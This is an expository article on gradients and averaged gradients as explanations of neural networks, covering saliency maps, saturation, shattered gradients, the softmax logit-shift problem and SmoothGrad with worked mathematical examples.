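# Single-point derivatives and averaged derivatives as explanations of neural networks

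## Derivatives as explanations of a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a trained neural network produces its outputs. One of their older tools, which takes relatively little computation, is the derivative. A researcher takes one input, computes how steeply the output would rise or fall if each part of that input changed slightly, and treats the parts with steep slopes as the ones that mattered. The same calculation works for values inside the network. A single derivative describes the network at only one point. Several methods now use an average of many derivatives instead, taken over noisy copies of the input, along a path between two inputs, or over a whole collection of texts.

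### Gradient, Jacobian and linearization

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this function as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the results. Training sets the weights and constants, and after that the network's function no longer changes. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

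Let f(x) be one output of the network, such as the score for "cat". The slope of f with respect to input i is the change in f divided by the change in that input, in the limit as the change in the input goes to zero. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input. A network with many outputs has a gradient for each, and stacking the gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the slope of output j with respect to input i.

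*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the slow way to get a gradient, which is to run the network once on the original image and then once more for each input number, with that number changed slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,529 runs. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass, by multiplying the slopes of the individual steps from the output back to the input. This speed is a large part of the method's appeal.

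The gradient also gives a forecast. The first-order Taylor approximation is

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · h,

where h is the change in the input and ∇f(x) is the gradient: multiply each input's change by its slope and add up. Using this formula in place of the network is called local linearization. Consider a toy network with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 3), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the point (1, 1) the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). Raise x₁ by 0.1 and the linearization predicts 0.55; the true output is 0.5498. Raise x₁ by 2 and the linearization predicts 1.5, a value the network cannot produce at all. The true output is 0.982.

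### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many networks use an activation function that makes the linearization exact up to a certain distance, but not beyond it. The rectifier, or ReLU, returns max(0, a), so a unit with a negative input is off and outputs zero, while one with a positive input is on and passes it through unchanged. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to a single formula, Tx + t. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives T as the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of the units that are off set to zero.

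T is the Jacobian. It is the same for all inputs that switch on the same units. Such a set of inputs is called a linear region, and the linearization is exact within it. Across the boundary a different T applies, so the old gradient is not guaranteed to be accurate there. Exactly on the boundary the slope may not exist. By convention, backpropagation passes the slope back through a unit if the unit's input was positive and passes back zero otherwise.

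How far a gradient can be trusted therefore depends on how large the regions are. Montúfar and colleagues prove that a network with N rectifier units has at most 2ᴺ regions. The number can be lower. For example, three units with a two-dimensional input produce at most seven regions rather than eight, because three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. But adding layers can multiply the regions quickly. In an example from *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, four rectifier units combine into a function that zigzags between 0 and 1 with slopes of 4, −4, 2.5 and −10. Feeding the result through an identical second layer gives 16 pieces, and L layers give 4ᴸ.

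The slopes multiply too. Between x = 0.90 and x = 0.91 the two-layer version rises with a slope of 100, and just after 0.91 it falls with a slope of −25, although its output stays between 0 and 1. These weights were chosen deliberately, and training need not produce a function this jagged, but the architecture allows it.

### From slopes to attributions

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed the gradient as an image. They began with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so they linearized it at the image in question and used the slopes instead. Each pixel's brightness in their saliency map is the largest absolute slope among its three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan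 and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about how networks behave and does not follow from the calculus.

Taking the absolute value of the derivative discards its sign. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reason for doing this with a ball. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, yet both are evidence for "ball". The sign is worth keeping for images of handwritten digits, where it is informative because the digit is always white.

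A feature's slope differs from its contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second. If the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, however, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Each figure is the slope multiplied by the amount invested. The method known as gradient times input uses the same product, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, as an attribution, a score for each feature's part in the output. It measures contributions relative to an input of zero. To use any other baseline, or reference input, one multiplies the slope by the difference between the feature's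 actual value and its baseline value.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for linear models, any attribution method meeting three common axioms must coincide with gradient times input. One of these axioms requires the scores to add up to the change in output. The choice of method is less settled for nonlinear networks, and Smilkov and colleagues list two awkward effects of multiplying by the input. A pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, so if black is zero, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies it correctly. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map where the gradient has none.

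### Inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, and much recent work takes derivatives with respect to their internal values. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of the residual stream as a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of material from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current stream. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds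 its output to the stream there. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The gradient with respect to a token's embedding is a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce it to one number. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, and its dot product with the embedding is the language-model version of gradient times input. Between two layers, the derivatives form a Jacobian, a square matrix that relates the residual stream at one position in the earlier layer to the stream in the later layer at the same position or any later one. Transformers are not piecewise linear, even with ReLU units, because attention weights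 depend on the vectors they multiply and each layer rescales its input by a quantity computed from that input. A linearization is therefore generally approximate, however small the step.

### Three questions

People use derivatives to answer three different questions, and the answers can disagree.

By definition, the gradient measures how a tiny change to the input would affect the network's output. Someone who wants to alter an image invisibly and flip its classification needs exactly these slopes. The gradient is odder as an explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anybody needs to know why a network made its prediction for one image rather than for an infinitesimally different one.

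Asking what removing a feature would do is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether it mattered. To measure this directly, we set the feature to a baseline value, run the network again and subtract the new output from the original. In the toy network at (1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.381, while gradient times input gives 0.5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.231, against an estimate of 0.25. Removing both lowers it by 0.453, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects, 0.612. No pair of scores can therefore match the effect of removing each feature alone and also sum to the joint effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of a network with n components would need a run for every subset, or 2ⁿ runs. Someone also has to decide what counts as removal, since setting a pixel to black still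 gives the network a pixel value.

Ancona and colleagues give an exact connection between removing a feature and the slope. When one feature is set to zero, the output drops by the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. In the toy network, the slope in x₁ averages 0.381 over that range but is 0.5 at the feature's actual value. Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual value as if it were constant over the whole range.

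The slope at a single input doesn't show what a feature does in general, because the slope may differ at other inputs. An early solution, which *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) takes from older work, was to square each slope and average over the distribution of inputs. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, but it also discards the direction of the effect. The same problem arises inside language models, where, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in the current text.

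The term "global" can be misleading here. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution "global" when it measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline, but the attribution still concerns one input. Their global methods therefore estimate the effect of removing a feature from that input and don't describe the network's behavior on inputs in general. These distinctions matter little in a linear model, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

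What makes an explanation correct also depends on which question it is meant to answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Human approval is evidence only of plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it.

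Researchers cannot inspect a model's reasoning directly, so they commonly test whether an explanation is faithful by intervention. They erase the features with the highest scores and check whether the decision changes, or erase those with the lowest scores and check whether it stays the same. In this sense, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does when its inputs or internals change. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere. A gradient can perfectly describe the effect of tiny changes to a feature and still badly misrepresent the effect of removing it. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) states that such explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation they rely on.

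### Three averages

The choice of points determines what an averaged derivative describes. SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) averages over random noise around one input. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), averages along a line from a baseline to the input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read words off intermediate activations. The J-lens averages over a corpus of prompts.

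| Average | Example | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise average | SmoothGrad | The random noise added to the input | The network, the output score, the input at the centre |
| Path average | Integrated gradients | The position on the line from baseline to input | The network, the output score, both ends of the line |
| Population average | Jacobian lens | The prompt and the token positions within it | The network and the two layers the Jacobian connects |

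The three methods also return different things. SmoothGrad produces a slope for each pixel of one image. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, which gives the feature's contribution to one output. The J-lens produces one matrix per layer, which researchers can apply to activations from any prompt.

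## How a derivative at one point misleads

Backpropagation computes a gradient correctly, apart from rounding error. When the gradient is still a poor explanation, the cause is the shape of the function around the input, the way the network is built, or the choice of output to differentiate. Averaging removes only some of these causes.

### Rapid fluctuation

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so on an ordinary graph it would look like a straight line with slope 1. Its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle every 0.0063 units. The slope is negative at about 47% of points, so a researcher who picked a point at random would conclude almost half the time that raising x lowers the output. At x = 0 the slope is 11, and linearizing there gives an output of 11 at x = 1, where the true output is 1.008.

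A ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 1000 barely affects a function's value, but it can change the slope by as much as 10, because differentiation multiplies a wave's height by its frequency. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove more generally that if we break a network's function into waves of different frequencies, the gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency, so fine ripples can dominate the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use the same construction to show how little a network's performance constrains its gradient. Adding ε sin(mx) to the loss, the error measure that training minimizes, changes it by at most ε but can change each slope by as much as mε, and m can be arbitrarily large.

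Smilkov and colleagues found fluctuation of this kind in a real image classifier. They took one photograph, added a single sample of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved from the original to the noisy copy in small steps. The original and the noisy copy look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply, even relative to the largest slope in the whole gradient. They plotted only one pixel of one image, so the result doesn't show how common the fluctuation is.

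There are theoretical reasons to expect the derivative of a deep network to change sharply between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built rectifier networks with one input number, one output number and 200 units in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope followed something like a random walk from each input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the slope at one input did not help predict the slope at its neighbour.

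The slope of a rectifier network is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. When the weights are random, the slopes at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both inputs of a pair. Half the units that are on for the first input are therefore on for the second, so each layer halves the fraction of the first input's "on" paths that are also on for the second. After L layers the correlation between the two slopes is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

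Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. Residual networks have these connections throughout, and in them the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ. If the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalization, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1. For a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

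These theorems describe fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so the theorems alone can't explain the noise in a trained classifier's gradient. Transformers also have skip connections, since every layer adds to the residual stream. This suggests that their gradients shatter less than those of a plain network of equal depth, but the theorems don't cover attention.

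### Saturation

A derivative can also mislead when it is stable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 above it, because the rectifier's input is then negative and its output is zero. At x = 2 the slope is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1 and x is the only input. Gradients therefore violate a requirement the paper calls Sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

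Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, checked how often this happens in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They chose 30 random photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and brightened each one from black to its normal level. The winning class's probability flattened for all 30, and for most of them at about 20% of normal brightness. Some flattening is unavoidable because a probability can't exceed 1, but the logits and the activations in the intermediate layers flattened too.

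One photograph shows the effect on a saliency map. The network labelled the photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with steep slopes lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those areas and ran the network again, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the high probability did not depend on the blacked-out parts.

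A network's output can stay flat while the slopes for individual pixels are far from zero. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed the logit of the correct class along the line from an all-zero input to the real image, for 2,500 ImageNet images. On average, the logit completed 90% of its rise after 28% of the distance in the classifier Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. In an example from Inception-v3, the gradient shrank after the rise but stayed well above zero. The logit stayed nearly constant because the pixels' slopes largely cancelled along the line. The ordinary gradient is taken at the real image, where this flat stretch ends. Miglani and colleagues found that slopes from the flat stretch gave noisier maps, which agreed less well with the effects of removing pixels.

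Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that training causes saturation. They hypothesize that the gradients for an important feature are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned the feature well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, gradients would be least informative for confident, correct classifications, which are often the ones people want explained. Near-zero gradients are also a problem inside language models, where researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions.

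### Curvature

A derivative at one point can mislead even when the function is neither noisy nor flat there. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so gradient times input gives x a score of 18, twice the output. The score is too large because it uses the slope at x = 3 for the whole distance from 0 to 3, although the slope is only 2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0.

The linear forecast leaves out a remainder, R, the gap between the true output and the predicted one. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that treating the gradient as a list of contributions assumes that R stays roughly constant near the input, and that this assumption usually fails for neural networks. For x², R is the square of the change in x. When x goes from 3 to 0, the predicted drop is 18 and the true drop is 9, so R is 9. Halving the change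 in x would cut R to a quarter of that.

In a piecewise linear network, the second derivative of a logit is zero inside each linear region, so the gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes these boundaries as points of divergent curvature. It shows that the curvature of the surface of inputs with the same output limits how much the gradient can change between neighbouring inputs. Where the curvature is large, a tiny perturbation of an image can change its saliency map drastically while the output stays the same.

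Unlike the logits, the loss curves even inside a linear region, because it includes the softmax. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves that when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes, an explanation that includes second derivatives closely resembles one that uses slopes alone. When confidence is low, the two can differ significantly, so curvature from the softmax matters most there. A single-point derivative can still mislead at high confidence, because saturation is likely.

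### Patterns from pooling and striding

Convolutional image classifiers shrink the image as they process it, and the way they shrink it affects the gradient. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block, such as a two-by-two block. On the backward pass, that value receives the block's whole gradient and the other three receive zero, whereas average pooling would give each of the four a quarter. Strided convolution also distributes the gradient unevenly. A filter three values wide that moves two positions at a time covers every second position twice and the positions in between once. If its weights are equal and each placement matters equally to the output, the gradient alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 across the image, whatever the image contains.

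In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced such patterns through ResNet-50 by following the gradient backwards from the output and measuring how much of its variation was at a fine scale at each layer. The fine-scale share jumped at the max-pooling steps and stayed about level in between. An untrained copy of the network had a similar profile, so the pattern does not depend on anything the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the fine-scale variation. The older classifier VGG-16 behaved much the same way, and using a pooling stride of 1 in that network also reduced the variation.

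To test whether the fine-scale part of the gradient carries information, Muzellec and colleagues removed it and used the rest to predict the output after small changes to the input. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient, and much better than those from shuffled gradients, random ones or zeros. They conclude that the fine-scale part is noise. This conclusion depends somewhat on which input changes are considered, since a perturbation that alternated from pixel to pixel would act on the slopes they removed.

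Muzellec and colleagues then built FORGrad, a filter that removes the gradient's high frequencies. They chose the cut-off for each network and method to maximize a faithfulness score, which measures how the prediction changes as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance, and tested it on separate images. Filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, which suggests that averaging over noise leaves much of the high-frequency pattern. A second measure, the correlation between pixel scores and the effect of removing random sets of pixels, barely changed. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, because meaningless fine-grained maps scored 0.31 and meaningless smooth maps scored 0.14. Filtering helped less in a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, so these results probably have little bearing on language models.

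### The softmax shift

Researchers who draw saliency maps often differentiate a logit rather than a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this choice leaves the gradient open to arbitrary change. The softmax gives class i, with logit zᵢ, the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of logit i becomes ∇zᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

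Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with the logits 2x₁ for "cat" and x₂ for "dog". Adding 100x₃ to both logits, where x₃ is a corner pixel, changes the gradient of the cat logit from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 100). A saliency map would now highlight the corner pixel, even though it has no influence on any prediction.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG-19 by adding the same term to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The term was ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from a late layer's activations and the gradients with respect to them. Heatmaps computed from the logits had located a soccer ball or a dog, but after the alteration they moved to the top-left corner. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did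 not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the added term is therefore zero. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise by accident.

No average of gradients repairs this. Write E for an average over any collection of points. Averaging is linear, so

E[∇(zᵢ + g)] = E[∇zᵢ] + E[∇g].

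If g is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights c, then ∇g equals c at every point. Its average E[∇g] is therefore also c, whether the points are noisy copies of one image, steps along a path or a million different photographs. Because the gradient doesn't vary, averaging cancels nothing, and taking more samples doesn't help. In the cat and dog example, the corner pixel keeps its slope of 100 in all three kinds of average.

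Changing the output does work, because g cancels in the difference between two logits. It also cancels in the logarithm of a probability, whose gradient is ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, because the probabilities sum to 1. But the logit difference explains why the network favoured "cat" over "dog", so someone has to choose which classes to compare. Probabilities have a different drawback: they saturate, because the softmax multiplies the slope of a class's own logit by p(1 − p), as Miglani and colleagues show. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

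The argument proves only that a logit gradient can be meaningless. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients in ordinary networks look sensible when nothing in the loss requires it. They hypothesize that the logits also encode a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. They tested this with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training term improved the implicit image model in one version of the network and worsened it in another. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained.

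The gradients identified unimportant pixels better when the image model was improved and worse when it was degraded. More surprisingly, the improved network's gradients identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gradient map mainly describes how one network tells the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all.

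A function's gradient at a real input can also depend on its values at inputs that never occur. Suppose that two pixels have equal values in every real image. The functions x₁ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ then agree on all the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (100, −99). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) states a general theorem that a function fixed on a surface, such as the set of realistic images, can be extended beyond it with freely chosen slopes perpendicular to the surface. Unlike the shifted logits, these two functions make different predictions on unrealistic inputs, and their gradients accurately reflect that difference. Averaging over real images does not change either gradient.

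### The case for the derivative

In all these examples the derivative correctly gives the effect of a tiny change. At x = π/1000 the sine function has a slope of −9, and raising x by 0.0001 does lower the output by 0.0009. Changing x slightly from 2 leaves the saturated function's output the same. After the softmax shift, the corner pixel does raise the cat logit. Someone building adversarial examples, the invisibly altered images described earlier, can rely on the derivative.

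The noise in a saliency map may also accurately describe a jagged function, as Smilkov and colleagues allow. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained image classifiers that differed only in how sharply the rectifier bends at zero, with ten random starts for each of four data settings. Sharper bends gave grainier gradient maps in all four. The graininess therefore depends on how the network computes, and a method that smooths the map afterwards explains a smoother function than the network's own.

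This defence shows that the gradient is accurate, but not that it is relevant to someone who wants to know how removing the camera would change the prediction.

### Which failures an average can repair

The sine example is an easy case for averaging because the function has a trend beneath its ripples, which any average spanning many ripples will recover. The average slope over an interval is the change in f divided by the interval's width w, so it differs from 1 by at most 0.02/w. Over an interval of width 1, the slope is between 0.98 and 1.02. Averaging doesn't help when there is no trend to recover. Balduzzi and colleagues compare averaging fully shattered gradients over many inputs to integrating white noise, which leaves no clear trend.

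Averaging helps with saturation only if some of the sampled points fall where the function slopes. Around x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes x below 1, so the average slope stays at zero. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the samples fall below 1 and the average slope is 0.16. Averaging along the line from 0 to 2 gives a slope of 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the true change in the function's value, which is 1.

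Averaging over noise and averaging along a path differ more clearly when the function is curved. The slope of x² is 2x, so averaging it over symmetric noise around x = 3 gives 6, the same as the slope at 3, however many samples one takes. The average slope along the line from 0 to 3 is 3, and multiplying it by the distance, 3, gives 9, which is how much x² increases from 0 to 3.

Averaging should partly remove the patterns from max-pooling, because the position of the largest value in a block can change from one input to the next, which spreads the average slope over the block. It cannot remove the part of a striding pattern that falls on the same pixels in every image. It also does not address the softmax shift, which has to be handled by differentiating a different output, or slopes in directions along which real data never vary.

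## Averaging over noise around one input: SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at an input with the mean gradient over noisy copies of that input. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because they had found that the gradient fluctuates rapidly, which they argued makes its value at any one point less meaningful than a local average.

### The procedure

The method needs a trained network, an input x, one output f to explain, a noise scale σ and a number of samples n. It has three steps:

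1. Add an independent random number to each input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of f at this noisy copy by backpropagation.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients, then average them.

As a formula,

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where I is the identity matrix, so every input value gets independent noise of the same size.

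Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well for photographs, although the best value varied from image to image. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of roughly 26 to 51, which makes the picture visibly grainy. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Bacha and George (2025) still used 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* to clean up maps showing which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction.

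The evidence for SmoothGrad in the original paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no correct map to compare these with. They also call their explanation of the improvement a conjecture. Random noise might, for instance, affect some textures more than others.

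### The gradient of a blurred function

Averaging the network's output over the same noise gives a new function,

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where E is the average over all possible noise. Its value at x is a weighted mean of f's values around x, much as blurring a photograph replaces each pixel with a mean of its neighbours. Here, though, the neighbours are other possible inputs, not other pixels. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

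∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad converges to the right-hand side as n grows, so it estimates the gradient of a blurred network, which is a different function from the network that produced the prediction.

Swapping the derivative and the average in this way is valid if f has no jumps, has a slope almost everywhere, and has slopes that stay below some fixed bound. Rectifier networks meet these conditions. The swap fails for a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so its noisy gradients average to zero, even though the blurred step rises smoothly.

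Blurring also rounds off the corners between linear regions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a blurred rectifier network is infinitely differentiable, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most order L/σ, where L bounds how fast the original output can change.

### Stein's lemma

The noise average has a second formula that contains no derivatives. Start with one input. The density of the noise is p(ε) = exp(−ε²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), and its derivative is p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) p(ε). Integrating by parts gives

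E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ f′(x + ε) p(ε) dε = [f(x + ε) p(ε)] − ∫ f(x + ε) p′(ε) dε.

The bracketed term, taken between minus and plus infinity, is zero because the Gaussian shrinks much faster than a network's output can grow. Substituting for p′ leaves

E[f′(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

This is Stein's lemma. With many inputs, the same calculation for each coordinate gives the isotropic form, E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², in which ε is now a vector. The noise may also differ in size between inputs or be correlated across them, as described by a covariance matrix Σ. The density then satisfies ∇p(ε) = −Σ⁻¹ε p(ε), and the lemma becomes

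E[∇f(x + ε)] = Σ⁻¹ E[ε f(x + ε)].

For f(x) = x², the average of ε(x + ε)² is 2xσ², because the odd powers of ε average to zero. Dividing by σ² gives 2x, the correct slope. The derivation doesn't depend on the input being an image, so it also applies to Gaussian noise added to activations inside a language model.

The right-hand side needs only the network's outputs. Someone who can query a model but can't see its weights can estimate it by adding noise to the input, multiplying each output by its noise, averaging the products and dividing by σ². This works even for the step function. With the input at the jump and σ = 0.1, it gives a slope of 3.99, the true slope of the blurred step.

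But function values give a much noisier estimate. For f(x) = x at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, backpropagation returns a slope of exactly 1 for every sample, while the product ε f(x + ε)/σ² has a standard deviation of about 10. Subtracting f(x) from each output first reduces this to 1.4 without changing the expected result. Pairing each noise vector with its negative also cancels f(x). *SmoothHess* (2023), which uses Stein's lemma to estimate the second derivatives of the blurred network, reports that such pairs can speed up convergence.

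The number of inputs is a harder problem, because the noise on every other pixel also changes the output. For a linear function of 150,528 pixel values with equal slopes, estimating each slope from 50 samples would give an error about 55 times the slope, even after subtracting f(x). Backpropagation would compute every slope exactly from one sample.

### Noise scale and sample count

The rippled function from earlier, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), shows what each setting controls. Blurring leaves the straight line alone and multiplies the ripple by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). The blurred slope is therefore

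1 + 10 exp(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x).

With σ = 0.001 the factor is 0.61, so the slope still swings by about 6 on either side of 1, from −5.1 to 7.1. With σ = 0.005 the factor is about 0.000004 and the swing is negligible. That result holds for the exact average, but SmoothGrad uses a finite sample. The individual slopes still range from −9 to 11, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the mean of 50 of them has a typical error of 7.1/√50, or about 1.0, which is as large as the slope of the trend.

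| σ | Slope the average converges to at x = 0 | Typical error with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 7.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.002 | 2.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we want the slope of the trend, the bias is the gap between the middle column and 1, and more samples don't reduce it. The sampling error in the last column shrinks with n, but slowly. At σ = 0.005, reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples. At σ = 0.0001, the 50 slopes are almost identical, so a researcher who judged the result by its stability would be confident in a slope eleven times too steep.

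If we instead want the effect of a tiny change at x = 0, the correct answer is 11, and the bias in the table grows with σ. The choice of σ therefore sets the size of change that the explanation describes.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a general bound on the sampling error. The number of samples needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to that error, but only with the logarithm of the number of input features. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that the largest gradient depends on the network's weights, so a sample count that is enough for one network may be too small for another with larger gradients.

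### A low-pass filter

The sine calculation follows a general rule. Blurring multiplies the height of any wave of frequency ω in the network's function by exp(−σ²ω²/2), and differentiation multiplies it by ω. Together they multiply it by ω exp(−σ²ω²/2), which rises until ω = 1/σ and then falls quickly. Blurring nearly removes ripples much finer than σ and leaves broad trends almost unchanged. Smilkov and colleagues had this explanation in mind.

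The rule concerns how the output varies as the input changes. It doesn't directly apply to fine patterns across the pixels of a finished map, such as those caused by striding.

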